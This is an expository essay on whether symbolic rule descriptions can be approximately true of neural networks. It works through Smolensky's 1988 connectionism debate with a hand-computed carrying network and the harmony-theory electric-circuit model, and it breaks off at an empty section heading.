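# Can rule-level descriptions of neural networks be approximately true?

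## Networks, rules and levels of description

An artificial neural network is a collection of simple numerical elements joined by connections of varying strength. Its behaviour follows from equations that add and multiply numbers and contain no words, digits or rules of grammar. People still describe networks as following rules, such as carrying the one or adding "-ed" to make a past tense. They find these descriptions useful because a person can follow a short rule but not millions of multiplications.

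Cognitive scientists have long disputed whether rule-level descriptions of neural networks can be true. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, a paper on the use of networks to study minds, Paul Smolensky (1988) argued that they can be approximately true, much as classical mechanics is approximately true of a quantum world. Critics replied that a network either implements the rules exactly or does not have them at all. To judge between these views, we need to know what a network computes, what it takes to describe a system by rules, and what it looks like when two descriptions of one machine agree perfectly.

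### Units, weights and the activation vector

Each element of a network, a unit, holds one number, its activation. Each connection carries a number too, its weight. The influence of one unit on another is the first unit's activation multiplied by the weight between them, so a positive weight lets an active unit push its neighbour up and a negative weight lets it push its neighbour down. In the commonest kind of network a unit adds up the influences on it, adds a constant of its own called a bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function f:

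aⱼ(t+1) = f( Σᵢ wⱼᵢ aᵢ(t) + bⱼ )

Here aᵢ(t) is the activation of unit i at time t, wⱼᵢ is the weight from unit i to unit j, and bⱼ is the bias of unit j. A common choice for f is the logistic function, f(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with 0 mapped to 1/2.

Three units are enough to work an example by hand. Let two of them, x and y, hold the two digits in one column of an addition. The third unit, c, receives connections from x, from y and from itself. All three weights are 3 and the bias is −29, so the update is

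c(new) = f(3x + 3y + 3c − 29).

An experimenter starts c at 0, sets x and y to the digits of the rightmost column, updates c once, then moves one column to the left and repeats. For 995 + 5, the total inside f in the first column is 15 + 15 + 0 − 29 = 1, so c becomes f(1), which is 0.73. In the second column the total is 27 + 0 + 2.19 − 29 = 0.19, and c becomes 0.55. In the third it is 27 + 0 + 1.64 − 29 = −0.36, and c becomes 0.41.

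| Column, from the right | Digits | Carry in school arithmetic | Activation of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 + 5 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Second | 9 + 0 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Third | 9 + 0 | 1 | 0.41 |

The activation vector is the list of all the activations at one moment. In the example, it is (9, 0, 0.73) just before the second update. Given the weights, the current vector and any outside input, the equation determines the next vector. This makes a network a dynamical system, meaning a state together with a law for how the state changes. The solar system is the textbook example, with the planets' positions and velocities as the state and Newton's laws as the law of change. Smolensky's own networks change continuously in time and obey differential equations, which people approximate on digital computers using the step-by-step form above. In a layered network, where activity passes once from input to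 output, the layers take the place of the time steps.

The weights hold all of the network's information about its task. In this example, they were chosen by hand. In a learning network, a second equation, the learning rule, adjusts them over many examples to reduce error. The numerical equations by which units change one another's activations are the network's low-level dynamics.

### What a rule-level description is

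Children learn to add written numbers one column at a time, starting at the right with a carry of 0. In each column, they add the two digits and the carry. If the total is ten or more, they write down the total minus ten and make the carry 1; otherwise they write down the total and make the carry 0. Then they move left and repeat. After the last column, they write down the carry if it is 1.

Everything in the method is discrete. A digit is one of ten symbols, a carry is 0 or 1, and the condition "ten or more" either holds or fails. A rule-level description likewise presents a system as stated rules that change discrete symbols or variables step by step.

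A rule can be true or false of a network only if someone supplies a translation between them. The carry rule describes carries, but the three-unit network has only activations. One natural translation counts c as a carry of 1 when it is above one half and as 0 when it is below, and the experimenter can then write down the answer digits accordingly. Under that translation, the network agrees with the rule in the first two columns of 995 + 5 and disagrees in the third.

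A rule can describe a device that has no copy of the rule inside it. In *Issues in Symbol Processing*, the computer scientist David Touretzky (1987) gives the example of a thermostat, which turns the furnace on if the temperature is below the setting and off otherwise. That rule predicts the thermostat's behaviour accurately, but no component reads and executes it. The thermostat's physical construction links temperature to furnace in the way the rule summarises. Even the best-known defenders of symbols in the mind, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, accept something like this. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, they require a system's symbols to be real physical structures that cause what the system does, but they don't require the system to store its rules explicitly. So searching a network's weights for a written rule would not settle whether the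 rule describes the network.

The three-unit network is unusually easy to translate because one unit alone computes the carry. Researchers call such networks localist. In most trained networks, a concept corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Smolensky points to a 1986 network by David Rumelhart and James McClelland that turned English verbs into their past tenses. People think of that task in terms of words such as "go" and "went", but the network's units stood for fine phonetic features, and "go" was a large pattern over them. One such feature was roughly "a rounded sound with a front sound before it and a back sound after it". Smolensky distinguishes description at the conceptual level, which uses the concepts people use for a task, from description at the subconceptual level, which uses single units and connections.

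### Exact agreement in an ordinary computer

In an ordinary computer, different levels of description agree exactly. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) lays out the standard hierarchy, which runs from physical devices at the bottom through electrical circuits and logic to programs at the top. The medium changes at each level, from electrons to voltages to bits to symbolic expressions, and processing changes from continuous and parallel at the bottom to discrete and serial at the top. Yet a programmer can define and use the program level without knowing any electronics, and an engineer can also define every part of it in terms of the level below. Newell considers neither definition more fundamental, but holds that both must exist and must agree.

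When a computer runs the carry method, its circuits represent the carry as a voltage that varies slightly each time. A logic circuit treats every voltage within a certain band as a 1 and outputs a new voltage close to the standard value for 1, so small differences disappear before they reach the next column. In the three-unit network, these differences persist. A carry of 0.73 enters the second column, leaves it as 0.55, and falls below one half by the third.

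A lower level implements a higher-level description when that description holds exactly because of how the lower level works. Smolensky concludes that anyone who wants to predict what the system will do can ignore everything below the highest level that describes it exactly. For example, a programmer can predict what a correct program will print without knowing the voltages in the computer.

Newell cautions that real computers match their higher-level descriptions only to a degree, because a hardware fault can cause behaviour that makes no sense in terms of the program. So "exact" here means exact as long as the hardware works as designed, which it nearly always does on a modern machine.

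The phrase "as designed" matters because, as Newell also points out, only special kinds of electronic circuit have a logic-level description. Touretzky explains that a computer has one because its engineers constrained the circuitry in advance to carry out a set of instructions. One can therefore describe theemputer's instructions instead of its transistors without losing information about the computation. A learning procedure changes weights to reduce error, with no constraint that the resulting network have an exact symbolic description. Trained networks are therefore not guaranteed to have such descriptions, but they may still have them. Touretzky thought a sufficiently rich task might force a network to develop a symbol-processing level.

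### True of the answers, or true of the working

The carry rule correctly predicts the three-unit network's answer for 99.91 per cent of the million ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. The network gives the wrong answer for the other 900 pairs, in which the last digits add to ten and the digits in each of the other two columns add to nine.

If a million of the network's answers, including its 900 mistakes, were copied into a printed table, the carry rule would predict the table's answers just as well as the network's. But the table contains no carry, and changing one entry changes only that answer. In the network, by contrast, if the experimenter resets c from 0.73 to 0 after the first column of 995 + 5, the next digit changes from 0 to 9, as the rule predicts for a sum that has lost its carry.

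A rule can fit a system's outputs without fitting the process that produces them. The harder question is whether a rule can be approximately true of how a network works if the network's equations contain no rules.

To judge whether a rule-level description is approximately true, one has to say how closely it must match the network and over which inputs. The range of circumstances in which a description holds to a stated accuracy is its domain of validity. This network's answers match the carry rule as long as no carry has to cross two or more consecutive columns whose digits add to nine. Two people could accept all of this arithmetic and still disagree about whether the rule is true. One might call it a good approximation with known limits. The other might call it false, arguing that the update equation is the true account and produces something that only resembles carrying for a few columns.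 More arithmetic on the same network would not obviously change either person's mind.

### Competence and performance

Linguists usually reconcile rules with errors by using Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what a system would do under ideal conditions, and performance, what it does under actual ones. A child who has learned to carry will still make mistakes in a long sum at the end of a tiring day. We still say the child was using the method they learned, because the mistake goes away with rest and a second try.

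A network's errors can sometimes be treated the same way, but the failure on 995 + 5 involved no noise or fatigue, and the network will give the same wrong answer every time. The same equation produces the correct result for 95 + 5 and the incorrect one for 995 + 5. Anyone who claims that the network's competence is addition has to specify, independently of the rule, the ideal conditions under which it would add correctly. If "ideal" just means "wherever the rule works", no error could count against the rule.

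Smolensky defines the distinction between competence and performance mathematically. A network's performance theory is the equation that governs its activations from moment to moment, and its competence theory is the function from inputs to the states the network finally settles into. On this view, the equation is fundamental and any rules have to be derived from it.

### From arguments about minds to tests on networks

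The dispute began as one about human minds. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds structures of physical symbols and has processes to create, modify, copy and destroy them. Newell and Simon conjectured that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. Fodor and Pylyshyn developed the related view that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols. These operations respond to the symbols' form, so one process can take any expression "P and Q" and produce "P". In 1986 Rumelhart, McClelland and their colleagues published two volumes on parallel distributed processing, and networks became popular again. Much of the argument centred on the past-tense network, which produced both "hugged" and "went" with no explicit rule for either. Some researchers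 went on to build symbol processors out of units, others hoped networks would lead to a revised account of symbols, and the most radical denied that symbolic descriptions of the mind were valid at all. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) looked back after 25 years and could not say clearly who had won.

Part of the difficulty was that neuroscientists in 1988 knew little about the laws by which the brain's activity changes, though they knew a great deal about how its hardware is arranged. Smolensky compared the modeller's position to trying to model the solar system from records of the planets' coloured bands, without Newton's laws. A claim that some rule approximates the brain's dynamics was therefore hard to check, because nobody had the equations for those dynamics to compare it with.

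The low-level equations of an artificial network are fully known, because people wrote the program that computes them. An experimenter can read every weight, record every activation, change one number in the middle of a calculation and run the rest again. Whether a rule describes the network can therefore be investigated by experiment as well as argument. But the equations do not identify which pattern of activity across many thousands of units, if any, corresponds to a part of the rule, such as the carry in addition. An investigator who picks the wrong pattern may reject a rule that describes the network well.

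## Smolensky's claim that symbolic rules are approximations

Smolensky's 1988 article sets out what someone who thinks networks are good models of the mind should believe about rules. It does not try to prove that networks are good models. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published it with critical commentaries and his reply. The reply contains his clearest account of how a rule could be approximately true, because several critics had misunderstood him.

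### Conscious rules and intuition

The claim covers only intuition, which for Smolensky includes perception, practised movement, fluent speech and an expert's feel for a problem. He contrasts this with consciously following rules, as a beginner in physics does when working through the steps in a textbook. He rejects the traditional view that an expert runs the same sort of rules as the beginner, only faster and unconsciously. Programs built on that view had proved too brittle to match human experts, and people seemed unable to write down common sense as rules. He offers these as reasons to try something else and doesn't claim to have refuted the view.

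Smolensky does accept that rules closely describe conscious rule-following, and he sketches how a network could follow rules in this way. The network stores a sentence such as "if the digits add to ten or more, carry one" as a pattern of activity. When the situation matches the first half of the sentence, the memory fills in the second half, and the network uses its command of language to turn that half into an action. It retrieves and carries out one sentence at a time, so a sequence of rules describes the process well. With enough practice, the connections produce the answer directly, before the memory has time to retrieve the first rule. In 1988 nobody could build a network with the command of language this sketch requires.

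The computer scientist John McCarthy challenged this account by pointing out that an English speaker can learn in a moment that Q and X have special sounds in Chinese names, whereas networks learn slowly. Smolensky answered that the reader memorises the new rule and applies it consciously when ordinary reading stalls on an un-English string of letters. He predicted that other conscious tasks would interfere with pronouncing such names until the reader had practised. McCarthy objected in *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)* (1988) that this leaves out foreign words that look like English ones but that readers pronounce differently because of the context. Ordinary reading would presumably not stall on those words.

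### The subsymbolic hypothesis

Smolensky makes three claims about intuition, which he numbers 8a to 8c:

- 8a: Intuition is a dynamical system whose state is an activation vector. The vector obeys a differential equation, and the system's knowledge lies in the weights.
- 8b: The concepts people use for the task correspond to patterns over many units, not to single units.
- 8c: Complete, formal and precise descriptions of intuition are generally tractable only at the subconceptual level, not at the conceptual level.

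Together they make up what Smolensky calls the subsymbolic hypothesis. The equations in 8a describe how units affect one another, but not how the pattern for one concept affects the pattern for another. An analyst has to work that out from the units, and Smolensky expects the result to be approximate in most cases. As an example of what this could mean, McCarthy (1987) suggested in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* that we might be able to express a new idea in symbols but still need the subsymbolic level to explain how someone came to think of it. His own research explored the opposite conjecture, that programmers could produce even creativity with symbols alone.

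A description is "complete" if it covers every aspect of the processing, "formal" if it lets us calculate predictions, and "precise" if it holds without approximation or idealisation. Smolensky thinks descriptions of intuition in terms of concepts can be true and useful but will lack at least one of these qualities.

The three-unit adding network illustrates each shortfall. "A column whose digits add to ten or more produces a carry" is exactly true of the network but incomplete, because it leaves out columns that add to nine. "Carries fade as they pass through nines" is true but informal. The school rule covers every column and gives definite answers but is imprecise, because the network departs from it on 900 of the million pairs.

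Eric Dietrich and Chris Fields pointed out in their commentary that anyone with the equations and a fixed translation from patterns to concepts could calculate the concepts' behaviour as accurately as they liked. Smolensky replied that they had ignored the word "tractable" in his claim. A description can exist in principle and still be useless for building models, making predictions or explaining anything. He added that the translation is imprecise, because the pattern for coffee in a cup differs from the pattern for coffee in a can.

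Touretzky read Smolensky's hypothesis as a claim that an accurate symbolic account is impossible in principle. Smolensky was partly to blame, because his one-sentence summary omits "tractable" and states flatly that the system "does not admit" such an account. The version with "tractable" is easier to defend, and it makes the claim a matter of degree.

For numbers up to 999, for instance, a short description in terms of digits is exact: the adding network adds by carrying, except that it answers 0 if the total is 1000 and the last digits are not both 0. For longer numbers there are more exceptions. A carry that starts in a column adding to ten is usually lost at the second nine, and one that starts in a column adding to eleven or more is lost at the third. A trace left in c by columns further to the right can also help a carry get through one more nine. We could state this in terms of digits,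 but the corrected rule would soon be harder to use than the update equation. If 8c is right, the same happens on a much larger scale in networks that model intuition.

### Between elimination and implementation

Many commentators assumed that either a network implements the rules or the rules are a fiction. Smolensky called this assumption the Extremist Fallacy. Critics who made it had placed him in opposite camps. Touretzky credited him with defining the eliminative position, while Hanson said the same article took a strongly implementational view. Others concluded that he was incoherent.

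In his reply, Smolensky set out a range of positions:

| Position | Status of symbolic rules | Status of network equations |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminativism based on neurons | Folklore | Folklore |
| Eliminativism based on networks | Folklore | Exactly correct for the whole cognitive system |
| Limitivism (his own view) | Approximately correct | Exactly correct for the whole cognitive system |
| Revisionism | Exactly correct after revision | Exactly correct for the part of the system that is a network |
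| Implementationalism | Exactly correct | Exactly correct, but irrelevant to the cognitive architecture |

Smolensky uses "implementation" strictly, for the exact agreement between levels found in an ordinary computer. Under Hypothesis 8c, networks do not implement symbolic accounts of intuition in this sense. Revisionists usually picture the mind as a symbolic computer that uses networks for some jobs, such as memory and pattern matching.

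Eliminativists hold that nothing systematic connects the equations to the rules, so any agreement between them is an accident. The philosopher Stephen Stich defended this view in his commentary, arguing that retraining a network changes weights throughout it, so we generally can't find a stable cluster of elements that stands for a particular proposition before and after. In *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)*, McCarthy imagined an ordinary computer with a holographic memory, which spreads every item, including each instruction, across the whole medium. The computer would run its programs as before. The example shows that spread-out storage doesn't prove that a system has no symbols, so Stich would also need to show that nothing in the network functions as a symbol.

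These positions lead to different research. Suppose someone has written a symbolic program that understands sentences. A revisionist might replace the program's memory with a network and leave the rest alone. An implementationalist would build a network for each of the program's basic operations, which would preserve the program exactly. Smolensky would first ask which parts of human behaviour the program captures and which of its ideas account for that success. He would then look for a natural way to realise those ideas in a network, hoping to also capture the behaviour the program misses.

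### Refinement and approximate explanation

Smolensky calls the relation he has in mind refinement. A network's equations refine a set of rules if the equations entail that the rules hold approximately, within limits. He pairs this with a Principle of Approximate Explanation, which goes as follows:

1. Take the lower-level laws, in this case the network's equations.
2. Specify a range of circumstances, C.
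3. Show, by proof or by a looser argument from those laws, that the higher-level rules hold in C to a certain degree of approximation.
4. Use the rules to explain what happens in C, to that degree of approximation.

In a few special cases within C, someone may also find a more exact explanation that derives the behaviour directly from the equations, but Smolensky expects the approximate explanation to be the only one available for most cases. He calls the lower-level account complete only in the sense that its laws apply to everything the system does, whether or not they supply an explanation of it.

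The adding network is small enough that we can do all four steps. Let C be the sums in which no carry has to cross two consecutive columns that add to nine. If the digits in a column add to ten or more, the total inside f is at least 1, so c is at least 0.73. If they add to eight or less, the total is at most −2, so c is at most 0.12. If they add to nine, c is at least 0.55 when a carry was newly produced in the previous column, and below 0.2 when there is no carry. The cut-off is one half, so throughout C the network carries when the school rule does. We can therefore explain why the network gets 100 for 95 + 5 by saying that the 5s produced a carry, but we can't use the rule to explain its answer to 995 + 5, because that sum lies outside C.

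The third step distinguishes refinement from a good fit. If we had only found that 99.91 per cent of the network's answers matched the rule, we would have no reason to expect the match to continue on longer numbers, and we would not know where it would fail.

Some philosophers ask for less than this. Andy Clark held that a high-level vocabulary is legitimate as long as it groups systems in an interesting and useful way. John Sutton, in a chapter of *Perspectives on Cognitive Science*, edited by Slezak, Caelli and Richard Clark (1995), objected that this standard doesn't explain why high-level explanations work. He wanted at least a weak form of reduction between the levels. On Smolensky's principle, the carry rule works in C because the update equation makes it work there, which is the kind of reason Sutton wanted.

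### The limits in which rules become exact

The name "limitivism" comes partly from mathematics. Smolensky expects rules to become exact as certain quantities in a network approach extreme values, much as physicists recover classical mechanics from quantum mechanics for heavy, slow bodies. He lists several of these limits:

- The number of units or the strength of the connections grows towards infinity. Soft preferences then become hard rules, and limits on memory capacity drop out.
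- The time allowed for settling or learning grows towards infinity. Networks that search or learn partly at random then reach the results that theory predicts for them.
- The overlap between the vectors stored in memory shrinks to zero. Memories then stop interfering with one another.

Suppose we strengthen the adding network's connections by multiplying its weights and bias by ten, so that the weights become 30 and the bias −290. For 995 + 5, the total inside f is now about 10 in all three columns, so c stays above 0.9999 and the network carries correctly. But c would reach exactly 1 only in the limit of infinitely strong connections.

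The overlap between two vectors is their inner product, which we get by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have an inner product of 0.6. Suppose a simple linear memory has stored a different item with each of them. If we give it the first vector as a cue, it returns the right item plus 0.6 times the wrong one. If the vectors are instead (1, 0) and (0, 1), their inner product is 0 and the memory returns only the right item. A symbolic description in which each item has its own location is exact for the second pair of vectors but only approximate for the first.

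Smolensky's list doesn't include how quickly the error shrinks as a network approaches each limit. For a small model of reasoning about electrical circuits, he could cite a proof that the network answers well-posed questions correctly given unlimited time. Real networks have finite time and units, so to judge how good a rule is, we need to know how large the error is as well as that it eventually vanishes.

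Smolensky later allowed for more exactness in one respect. His 2012 essay *Cognition* describes how a designer can assign strings of symbols such as "b", "ab" and "aab" to particular activation vectors and then, for a significant class of functions on strings, find weights that turn each input's vector into the vector for the correct output. Such a network might compute the function "put an a in front", which we could describe perfectly in symbols. Its process would still consist of multiplying and adding numbers, none of which stands for an "a". So a symbolic rule can describe exactly what a network computes without describing how the network computes it.

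### The thermostat with a bouncing switch

Touretzky tested the 1988 position on a much simpler device. His commentary returns to the thermostat and its on-off rule. Now suppose that the switch bounces a few times as it closes, and that the furnace gives out heat the instant it comes on. Each time the room cools past the setting, the temperature wobbles for a few milliseconds before it climbs. Nothing in the rule accounts for the wobble. Touretzky saw four ways to deal with it, and he found a parallel for each in the study of language:

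1. Ignore it as irrelevant. The thermostat's purpose is to control temperature over longer periods, and people can't feel the wobble. Linguists similarly leave out a speaker's breathing.
2. Classify it as a performance error, which a theory of competence need not explain. Linguists do this with ungrammatical remarks.
3. Treat it as important and write a more complicated rule that includes the time since the temperature last fell below the setting. This reproduces the wobble without explaining it. Linguists face a similar choice over people's trouble with sentences such as "the rat the cat the dog chased bit died".
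4. Conclude that thermostats have no symbolic level and model them with equations for contacts and springs.

Touretzky attributed the fourth response to Smolensky and thought it plainly excessive for a thermostat. He left the question open for language, where the effects of the underlying network might be as trivial as a bouncing switch or might shape the structure of language itself. If they did shape it, people who kept adding to their symbolic rules would end up with bizarre, contorted ones. He saw no convincing evidence yet that this would happen.

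Smolensky replied that he would instead write equations that correctly predict the bounce, then derive from them that the simple rule is approximately true. The derivation should also show how long the bounce hides the rule after each crossing, and identify conditions in which the rule fails altogether, such as when the temperature swings too fast for the thermostat to settle.

For example, suppose the bounce lasts 5 milliseconds. If the room cools past the setting once every 20 minutes, the rule is wrong at most about four millionths of the time. If the temperature crosses the setting every 10 milliseconds, the switch spends half its time bouncing, and the rule is a poor guide to what the furnace does.

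This is better than calling the bounce a performance error, because the equations determine which conditions count as ideal, rather than the rule's own success. But it changes what "competence" means. In notes for his commentary, McCarthy remarked that Smolensky's distinction didn't seem to be the linguist's, and that Smolensky appeared instead to have two levels of description of performance. That is a fair account of the thermostat, where the rule and the equations both describe what the furnace does, but the equations do so more accurately.

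The reply also leaves Touretzky's main question unanswered. Smolensky explained how to calculate the size of a rule's error, but nobody had the equations needed to do this for language.

### Whether any level is exact

The philosopher Robert Van Gulick objected that Smolensky never defines "exact", "complete" or "precise", and he saw no reason to expect a description of intuition to meet such a standard at any level. The brain might match a network model only approximately, just as the network matches the rules only approximately. If we stop demanding exactness, the conflict between the two approaches disappears, and a network could count as an implementation of a symbolic model in a looser sense.

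Van Gulick thought it more useful to ask which level offers powerful generalisations. In a gas, for example, the laws for pressure and temperature may be less exact than the mechanics of the molecules, but for many purposes they are the ones worth knowing, especially if they stay the same when the molecular details vary.

Smolensky agreed that we should look for powerful generalisations wherever they are. But he insisted that it also matters which level is exact, because that determines what researchers should build. If the symbolic level is exact, they can keep the symbolic design and find ways to run it on networks, but if it is only approximate, they have to rebuild ideas such as memory and attention starting from the units.

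This reply is incomplete when applied to human minds, because it explains why we would want to know which level is exact but gives no reason to think it is the level of network units. Smolensky concedes in his article that network models might be only rough approximations of the brain. McCarthy had a similar doubt in *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)*. He suggested that there might be no complete theory even at the subsymbolic level, just as the specification of a flip-flop is incomplete. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit, and engineers often leave its behaviour undefined for some combinations of inputs.

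The objection is much weaker against claims about artificial networks, because their equations are known and are exact apart from rounding and hardware faults. We can therefore define a rule's error as the difference between what the rule predicts and what those equations produce. Van Gulick's point about generalisations still applies, since we may learn very little from an exact list of weights about why a network behaves as it does.

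## How soft constraints produce rule-following

Smolensky's main example of a network that seems to follow rules is a network that answers questions about a single electric circuit. In the circuit, a battery drives current through two resistors, R₁ and R₂, connected one after the other. A typical question asks what happens to the current and the voltages if R₂ increases while R₁ and the battery stay the same.

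A physics student can work this out in four steps. The total resistance goes up, so the current goes down. Less current through an unchanged R₁ means a lower voltage across it. The two voltages must still add up to the battery's, so the voltage across R₂ goes up. Riley and Smolensky (1984), in *A Parallel Model of Sequential Problem Solving*, built a network that usually reaches the same answer without storing these steps. Smolensky (1986), in *Information Processing in Dynamical Systems*, set out the mathematics behind it, which he called harmony theory.

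### Feature units and knowledge atoms

Fourteen of the network's 79 units, the feature units, describe the circuit. Two units represent each of seven quantities: the two resistances, the total resistance, the current, the voltages V₁ and V₂ across the resistors, and the battery's voltage. The first unit in a pair is +1 if the quantity changes and −1 if it stays the same. The second is +1 for up and −1 for down, and it means nothing if the quantity stays the same. "The current goes down" is therefore (+1, −1). The network handles only directions of change, so it can't represent the fact that doubling the total resistance halves the current.

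The other 65 units are called knowledge atoms. Each one stands for a combination of changes that a law of the circuit allows. For example, Ohm's law (voltage equals current times resistance) allows "R₁ same, current down, V₁ down", so an atom stands for that combination, but no atom stands for "R₁ same, current down, V₁ up", which the law forbids. An atom has a connection of +1 to each feature unit that should be +1, −1 to each that should be −1, and no connection to the rest. Five laws apply to the circuit: Ohm's law for each resistor and for the circuit as a whole, the rule that the resistances add up, and the rule that the voltages add up. Each law allows 13 combinations of up, down and same, which makes 65 atoms.

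Each connection is a soft constraint. It favours a certain feature value when the atom is active, and it favours an active atom when the feature has that value. Unlike a rule such as "if the current falls and R₁ stays the same, V₁ falls", a soft constraint doesn't give a conclusion by itself, because other constraints can outweigh it. Adding a new constraint can overturn a conclusion that the old ones supported.

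### The harmony function

The harmony function H measures how well the active atoms fit the feature values:

H(r, a) = Σ_α σ_α a_α [ (r · k_α) / |k_α| − κ ]

Here r is the list of feature values, and a_α is 1 if atom α is active and 0 if it isn't. The list k_α holds the atom's connections, and |k_α| is the number that are nonzero. The product r · k_α is the number of connections that agree with the feature values minus the number that disagree. Each atom has a strength σ_α, which is always 1 in this network. The constant κ determines how well an atom's connections must match the feature values before activating the atom raises the harmony.

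The atom for "R₁ same, current down, V₁ down" has five connections. With κ at 0.75, the value used at the end of each run, a perfect match contributes 5/5 − 0.75 = 0.25 to the harmony. If V₁ is up instead of down, one connection disagrees and the contribution is 3/5 − 0.75 = −0.15, so the harmony is higher with the atom inactive. Once κ is above 2/3, only perfect matches raise the harmony in this network.

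A correct answer satisfies all five laws, so one atom for each law matches perfectly and the harmony can reach 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. An answer that breaks one law can reach at most 1.00. If a question has only one correct answer, finding it is therefore the same as finding the state with the highest harmony.

### A random search that cools

To ask a question, an experimenter fixes the feature units that describe what is given. The other feature units start with random values, and the atoms start inactive. The program then picks units at random and, for each one, calculates ΔH, the harmony with the unit set to 1 minus the harmony with it set to its other value. It sets the unit to 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ΔH/T)), where T is called the computational temperature. This is the logistic function of the adding network, except that its output is a probability. When T is high, each update is close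 to a coin toss. As T approaches zero, the program almost always sets the unit to the value with more harmony.

If T stays fixed for long enough, the probability of finding the network in a given state becomes proportional to exp(H/T). If a network consists of two unconnected parts, their harmonies add, but their probabilities multiply because the parts are independent. The relationship is exponential because exponentials are the only continuous functions that turn sums into products.

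Suppose a network can either follow a rule or break it, and breaking it lowers harmony by one unit. The chance of finding the rule broken is then 1/(1 + e^(1/T)). The table also shows the chance when there are a thousand ways to break the rule, each lowering harmony by one unit.

| Temperature | Chance the rule is broken, one way to break it | Chance the rule is broken, a thousand ways |
|---|---|---|
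| 1 | 0.27 | 0.997 |
| 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.043 |

The chance of breaking the rule is never zero at any temperature above zero, so the preference becomes a strict rule only in the limit as the temperature approaches zero. But here we can calculate the size of the error at each temperature. The error also depends on how many ways there are to break the rule, so a temperature low enough for one problem may be much too high for another.

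The figures in the table depend only on the ratio of H to T. Breaking one law in the circuit network lowers H by 0.25 units, so T would have to be a quarter as high to give the same figures.

Low temperatures also make mistakes hard to correct. If the network is in a wrong state and must first lose one unit of harmony to reach a better state, its chance of taking that step at T = 0.1 is about 1 in 22,000 per attempt. This is why the search starts at a high temperature and cools gradually. Smolensky proved that if T falls to zero slowly enough, the network ends in a state of maximum harmony with a probability that approaches 1.

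### From small updates to a chain of inferences

In the simulation, T fell from 4.0 to 0.25 over 40,000 updates, about 500 for each unit. The network was given "R₁ same, R₂ up, battery same" and produced the correct answer in 28 of 30 runs. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 78 to 99 per cent.

At first the units that weren't fixed flickered between their values. As the temperature fell, they settled one after another. Smolensky calls each update a microdecision and each settling of a circuit quantity a macrodecision, though he admits he has no natural formal definition of a macrodecision. To find the order of the macrodecisions, he averaged each unit's value over the 30 runs at each moment and noted when the average moved clearly away from zero.

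For comparison, Riley and Smolensky wrote a small production system, a program made of if-then rules that fire when their conditions are met. It answers the question with four rules:

1. If R₁ stays the same and R₂ goes up, the total resistance goes up.
2. If the battery stays the same and the total resistance goes up, the current goes down.
3. If R₁ stays the same and the current goes down, V₁ goes down.
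4. If V₁ goes down and the battery stays the same, V₂ goes up.

The network's averages settled in the same order, although the first two settled very close together. The givens match only one of the 13 atoms for adding resistances, the one in which the total goes up, so they steadily favour a rising total resistance from the start. Nothing steadily favours a change in the current until the total resistance stops flickering. Then "battery same, total resistance up" favours a falling current, and once the current settles, it favours a falling V₁. Ohm's law for R₂ doesn't settle V₂, because with less current and more resistance the voltage could go either way. Only the law that the voltages add up can settle V₂, and only once V₁ is steady, so V₂ settles last.

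Every unit keeps updating throughout the run, so the sequence appears only when we look at whole quantities over many updates. Whether a large system looks parallel or serial depends on how finely we analyse it, a point Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985) made about a closely related kind of network in *A learning algorithm for Boltzmann machines*.

There is some evidence that the settling is real. Smolensky tracked how much H fluctuated, divided by T², which physicists call the specific heat and use to find the temperature at which a material freezes. The specific heat peaked at about the time the total resistance and the current settled.

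The matching order is weaker evidence for rules than it first seems. In this question each step depends on the one before, so any process that spreads outwards from the givens would probably settle the quantities in this order. The order is also an average over 30 runs, so individual runs may not have followed it. Unlike the production system, which never revises a conclusion, the network can settle a quantity and then change it again while the temperature is high enough.

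### Where Ohm's law stops describing the network

The circuit laws describe the network's answers well when the question has one correct answer and the search is slow and ends at a low temperature. Outside those conditions, the description fails in several ways.

First, the search can get stuck. Suppose the network has correctly settled on more total resistance and less current, but has V₁ going up and V₂ going down. This state breaks only one of the five laws, Ohm's law for R₁, and its harmony is 1.00 when the four matching atoms are active. Both voltages have to change direction to reach the correct answer, but flipping V₁ alone spoils the match for the atom for the law that the voltages add up, which lowers the harmony by 0.40. At T = 0.05, the chance of that flip is about 0.0003 per update. A network that cools too quickly can therefore freeze in this state and give an answer in which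 less current through the same resistor produces more voltage.

Smolensky says performance "degrades gracefully" when time is short. That may be right, but Riley and Smolensky said they had not yet analysed how performance depended on the cooling schedule. They had also raised κ gradually during each run so that atoms with loose matches could take part early. Peter DeMarzo, who worked on the model with Smolensky, found that the model did better with κ held at 0.75 throughout.

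Contradictory questions make the network break a law however long it runs. Suppose we tell it that R₁ and the current stay the same, R₂ goes up and V₁ goes up. Ohm's law for R₁ doesn't allow this, so no state reaches a harmony of 1.25. In the best available state, the total resistance, V₂ and the battery's voltage all go up. This state satisfies the other four laws and has a harmony of 1.00. Smolensky says the system "can violate Ohm's Law if it has to", but won't otherwise. In classical logic, by contrast, any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

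The network also answers questions that don't contain enough information. Suppose R₁ goes up, R₂ goes down and the battery stays the same. Depending on the sizes of the changes, the total resistance could rise, fall or stay the same, and the current would then fall, rise or stay the same. All three possibilities satisfy every law, and in all of them V₁ goes up and V₂ goes down. The network will settle on one of the three, so its answer about the voltages is justified but its answer about the current is a guess. Ohm's law still describes the answer, but the network can't be described as drawing only conclusions that follow from the givens.

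Riley and Smolensky accept that someone could program a production system to handle all these cases, but they argue that the network needs no extra mechanisms for them, because the search that answers good questions also finds the best available answer to bad ones. This makes the circuit network a fairly good example of what Smolensky means by approximate explanation. We can use the equations to explain why the laws work for ordinary questions and to predict what the network will tend to do when the laws no longer apply.

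### Knowledge that the designers put in

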